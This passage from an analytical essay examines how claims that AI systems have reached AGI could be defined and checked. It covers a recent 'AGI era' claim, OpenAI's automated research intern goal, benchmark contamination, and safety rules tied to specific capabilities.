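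Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim succeeded only under a definition that lets the claimant choose the tasks. It failed under the DeepMind levels, the 100-point score and an approach based on how efficiently a system learns. The evidence under that approach was a 2025 ARC competition in which the best entry solved 24 per cent of the puzzles. There wasn't enough evidence about the replacement of workers to decide whether the claim met the Charter's definition. Aguilera Briones concluded that nobody can settle the claim until the claimant names a definition, a comparison group, a set of tasks and a certifier.

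That evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and Astra has since done far better on a newer ARC test, so the verdict on learning efficiency might now be closer. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, graded them and picked the claim. No one else has tested the method, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that other graders might get different results.

A definition written in advance can still be too loose. Forrester published its definition of AGI in August 2025 and declared 13 months later that Astra met it. The definition describes software that can act autonomously "across domains", but Forrester says Astra has reached only the first stage on its scale, which requires effective work within one domain under close supervision. Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. It names Marcus, who helped write the 100-point definition and now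 argues from ten requirements he set in a bet. That criticism is reasonable if the bet requires more than the 100-point definition did, but Forrester has also changed its own standard, by lowering it.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, three days after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that it had reached a narrower goal. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman had set the goal in October 2025, with a deadline of September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an "automated research intern" as a system that can do clearly specified research while people direct it, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

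This definition is much easier to check than "the AGI era". It specifies a kind of work, a length of task and the role of the human, and OpenAI chose the goal and the date before it knew the result. But the definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system that succeeds once in twenty attempts "can" do the task. OpenAI also judged the result itself, "according to our measurements". It used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. No consequence followed from reaching the goal, although OpenAI promised in general terms to slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe.

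The supporting figures don't settle the matter either. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher. eWeek points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which is shorter than the "few days" in the definition.

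The table puts these yardsticks through the four questions about operational content.

| Yardstick | What is measured? | What level counts? | Who decides? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's levels (2023) | Performance against skilled adults, and breadth | Five steps above "no AI" | Open | Nothing |
| DeepMind's profiles (2026) | Ten faculties | Open | Independent auditors | Nothing |
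| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Ten abilities | 100 points | Any grader | Nothing |
| Metaculus (2020) | Four tests | A pass mark for each | Metaculus | Forecasters gain or lose points |
| OpenAI's research intern (2026) | Research tasks | Tasks of a few days, with no success rate | OpenAI | Nothing specific |

### Rewriting "we are in the AGI era"

Brockman could have made a checkable claim based on the Charter's definition. It might have read like this:

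> By 30 June 2027, an independent laboratory will compare Astra, working without help, with experienced workers in 200 jobs chosen at random from the US payroll. We will call Astra AGI only if judges prefer its work in at least 113 of the jobs. If it passes, our nonprofit's safety committee will have 60 days to examine each later model before release. If it fails, we will withdraw the claim.

The laboratory could choose the jobs by picking 200 wage dollars at random and testing the job that each dollar pays for. Common and well-paid jobs would then come up more often, and the share of jobs Astra wins would estimate the share of all pay that goes to jobs it can win. The pass mark is 113 wins rather than 101 to allow for luck. If the true share were exactly half, Astra would reach 113 only about 4 per cent of the time.

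If Brockman said this, he could no longer choose a definition after seeing the results or leave readers to decide for themselves, and he would have to wait months for a verdict that might embarrass him. Physical jobs would count as losses unless Astra could control a suitable robot. If desk jobs earned 62.5 per cent of all pay, as in the town of 100 workers, about 125 of the 200 jobs would be desk jobs, and Astra would have to win nine out of ten of them. The consequence would also be hard on OpenAI, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after the original.

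An honest executive would benefit from agreeing to such a test, because it would give people a reason to believe him. A company that refused might expect to fail, or it might just dislike the cost.

Brockman could also have made a narrower claim about computer use, the ability he stressed at the launch. For example, he could have said that Astra finishes more of a secret set of office tasks than the median office worker does. That claim would be easy to check, and he could have made it without using the word AGI.

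### Objections to defining AGI at all

Once a test matters, companies have a reason to train for it. Suppose a model can really solve 40 per cent of a test's problems, but its developer has trained it on the answers to a third of them. It will score

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.4 = 0.6,$$

or 60 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions to catch this, and the DeepMind group would keep them secret. Secrecy has a price, because outsiders then can't see whether the questions are any good. Replacing old questions helps too, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare.

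A single threshold also hides uneven abilities. GPT-5 scored 57 overall, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores. Walsh told Information Age that the G in AGI probably means "there will never be a single test". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told the same publication that a high score shows strong performance on one benchmark but can't show that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence. She is right about any one benchmark. A verdict based on 200 jobs would be harder to dismiss, but it would measure paid work, and Johnson doubts that economic value should define general intelligence.

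Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to the goal itself and describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. For example, a shared word makes people think they agree on a goal when they don't, and the promise of generality lets researchers put off hard questions about what a system is for. They want the field to pursue several specific scientific, engineering and social goals, which would make claims easier to check. But if people need one unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is as vague as OpenAI's mission. Their argument also doesn't help someone judge a claim that a company has already made.

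### Rules without the word

Lawmakers and companies could leave AGI undefined and attach duties to particular abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list several that could arrive before or after AGI, including creating a pandemic pathogen, attacking critical infrastructure, and doing all AI research without people. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity already attaches duties to an ability.

This suits safety rules better because they need a different kind of threshold from a boast or a contract. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $M$ the cost of missing a real danger, and $F$ the cost of a needless delay. A regulator should act when

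$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If missing a danger would do 19 times as much harm as a needless delay, the regulator should act once the danger is 5 per cent likely. Someone who announces AGI should be far surer than that. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that some false alarms are acceptable in a rule meant to trigger protection early but not in a public verdict.

A list of abilities, though, covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, and a company can remove an item, as OpenAI did with persuasion. It also leaves out what a model tends to do, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately. The new terms could become as vague as "AGI". On the day of the intern announcement, Willison wrote of recursive self-improvement, "I think it's their new AGI." Outsiders could test whether a system meets the definition of the intern, but only if OpenAI let them.
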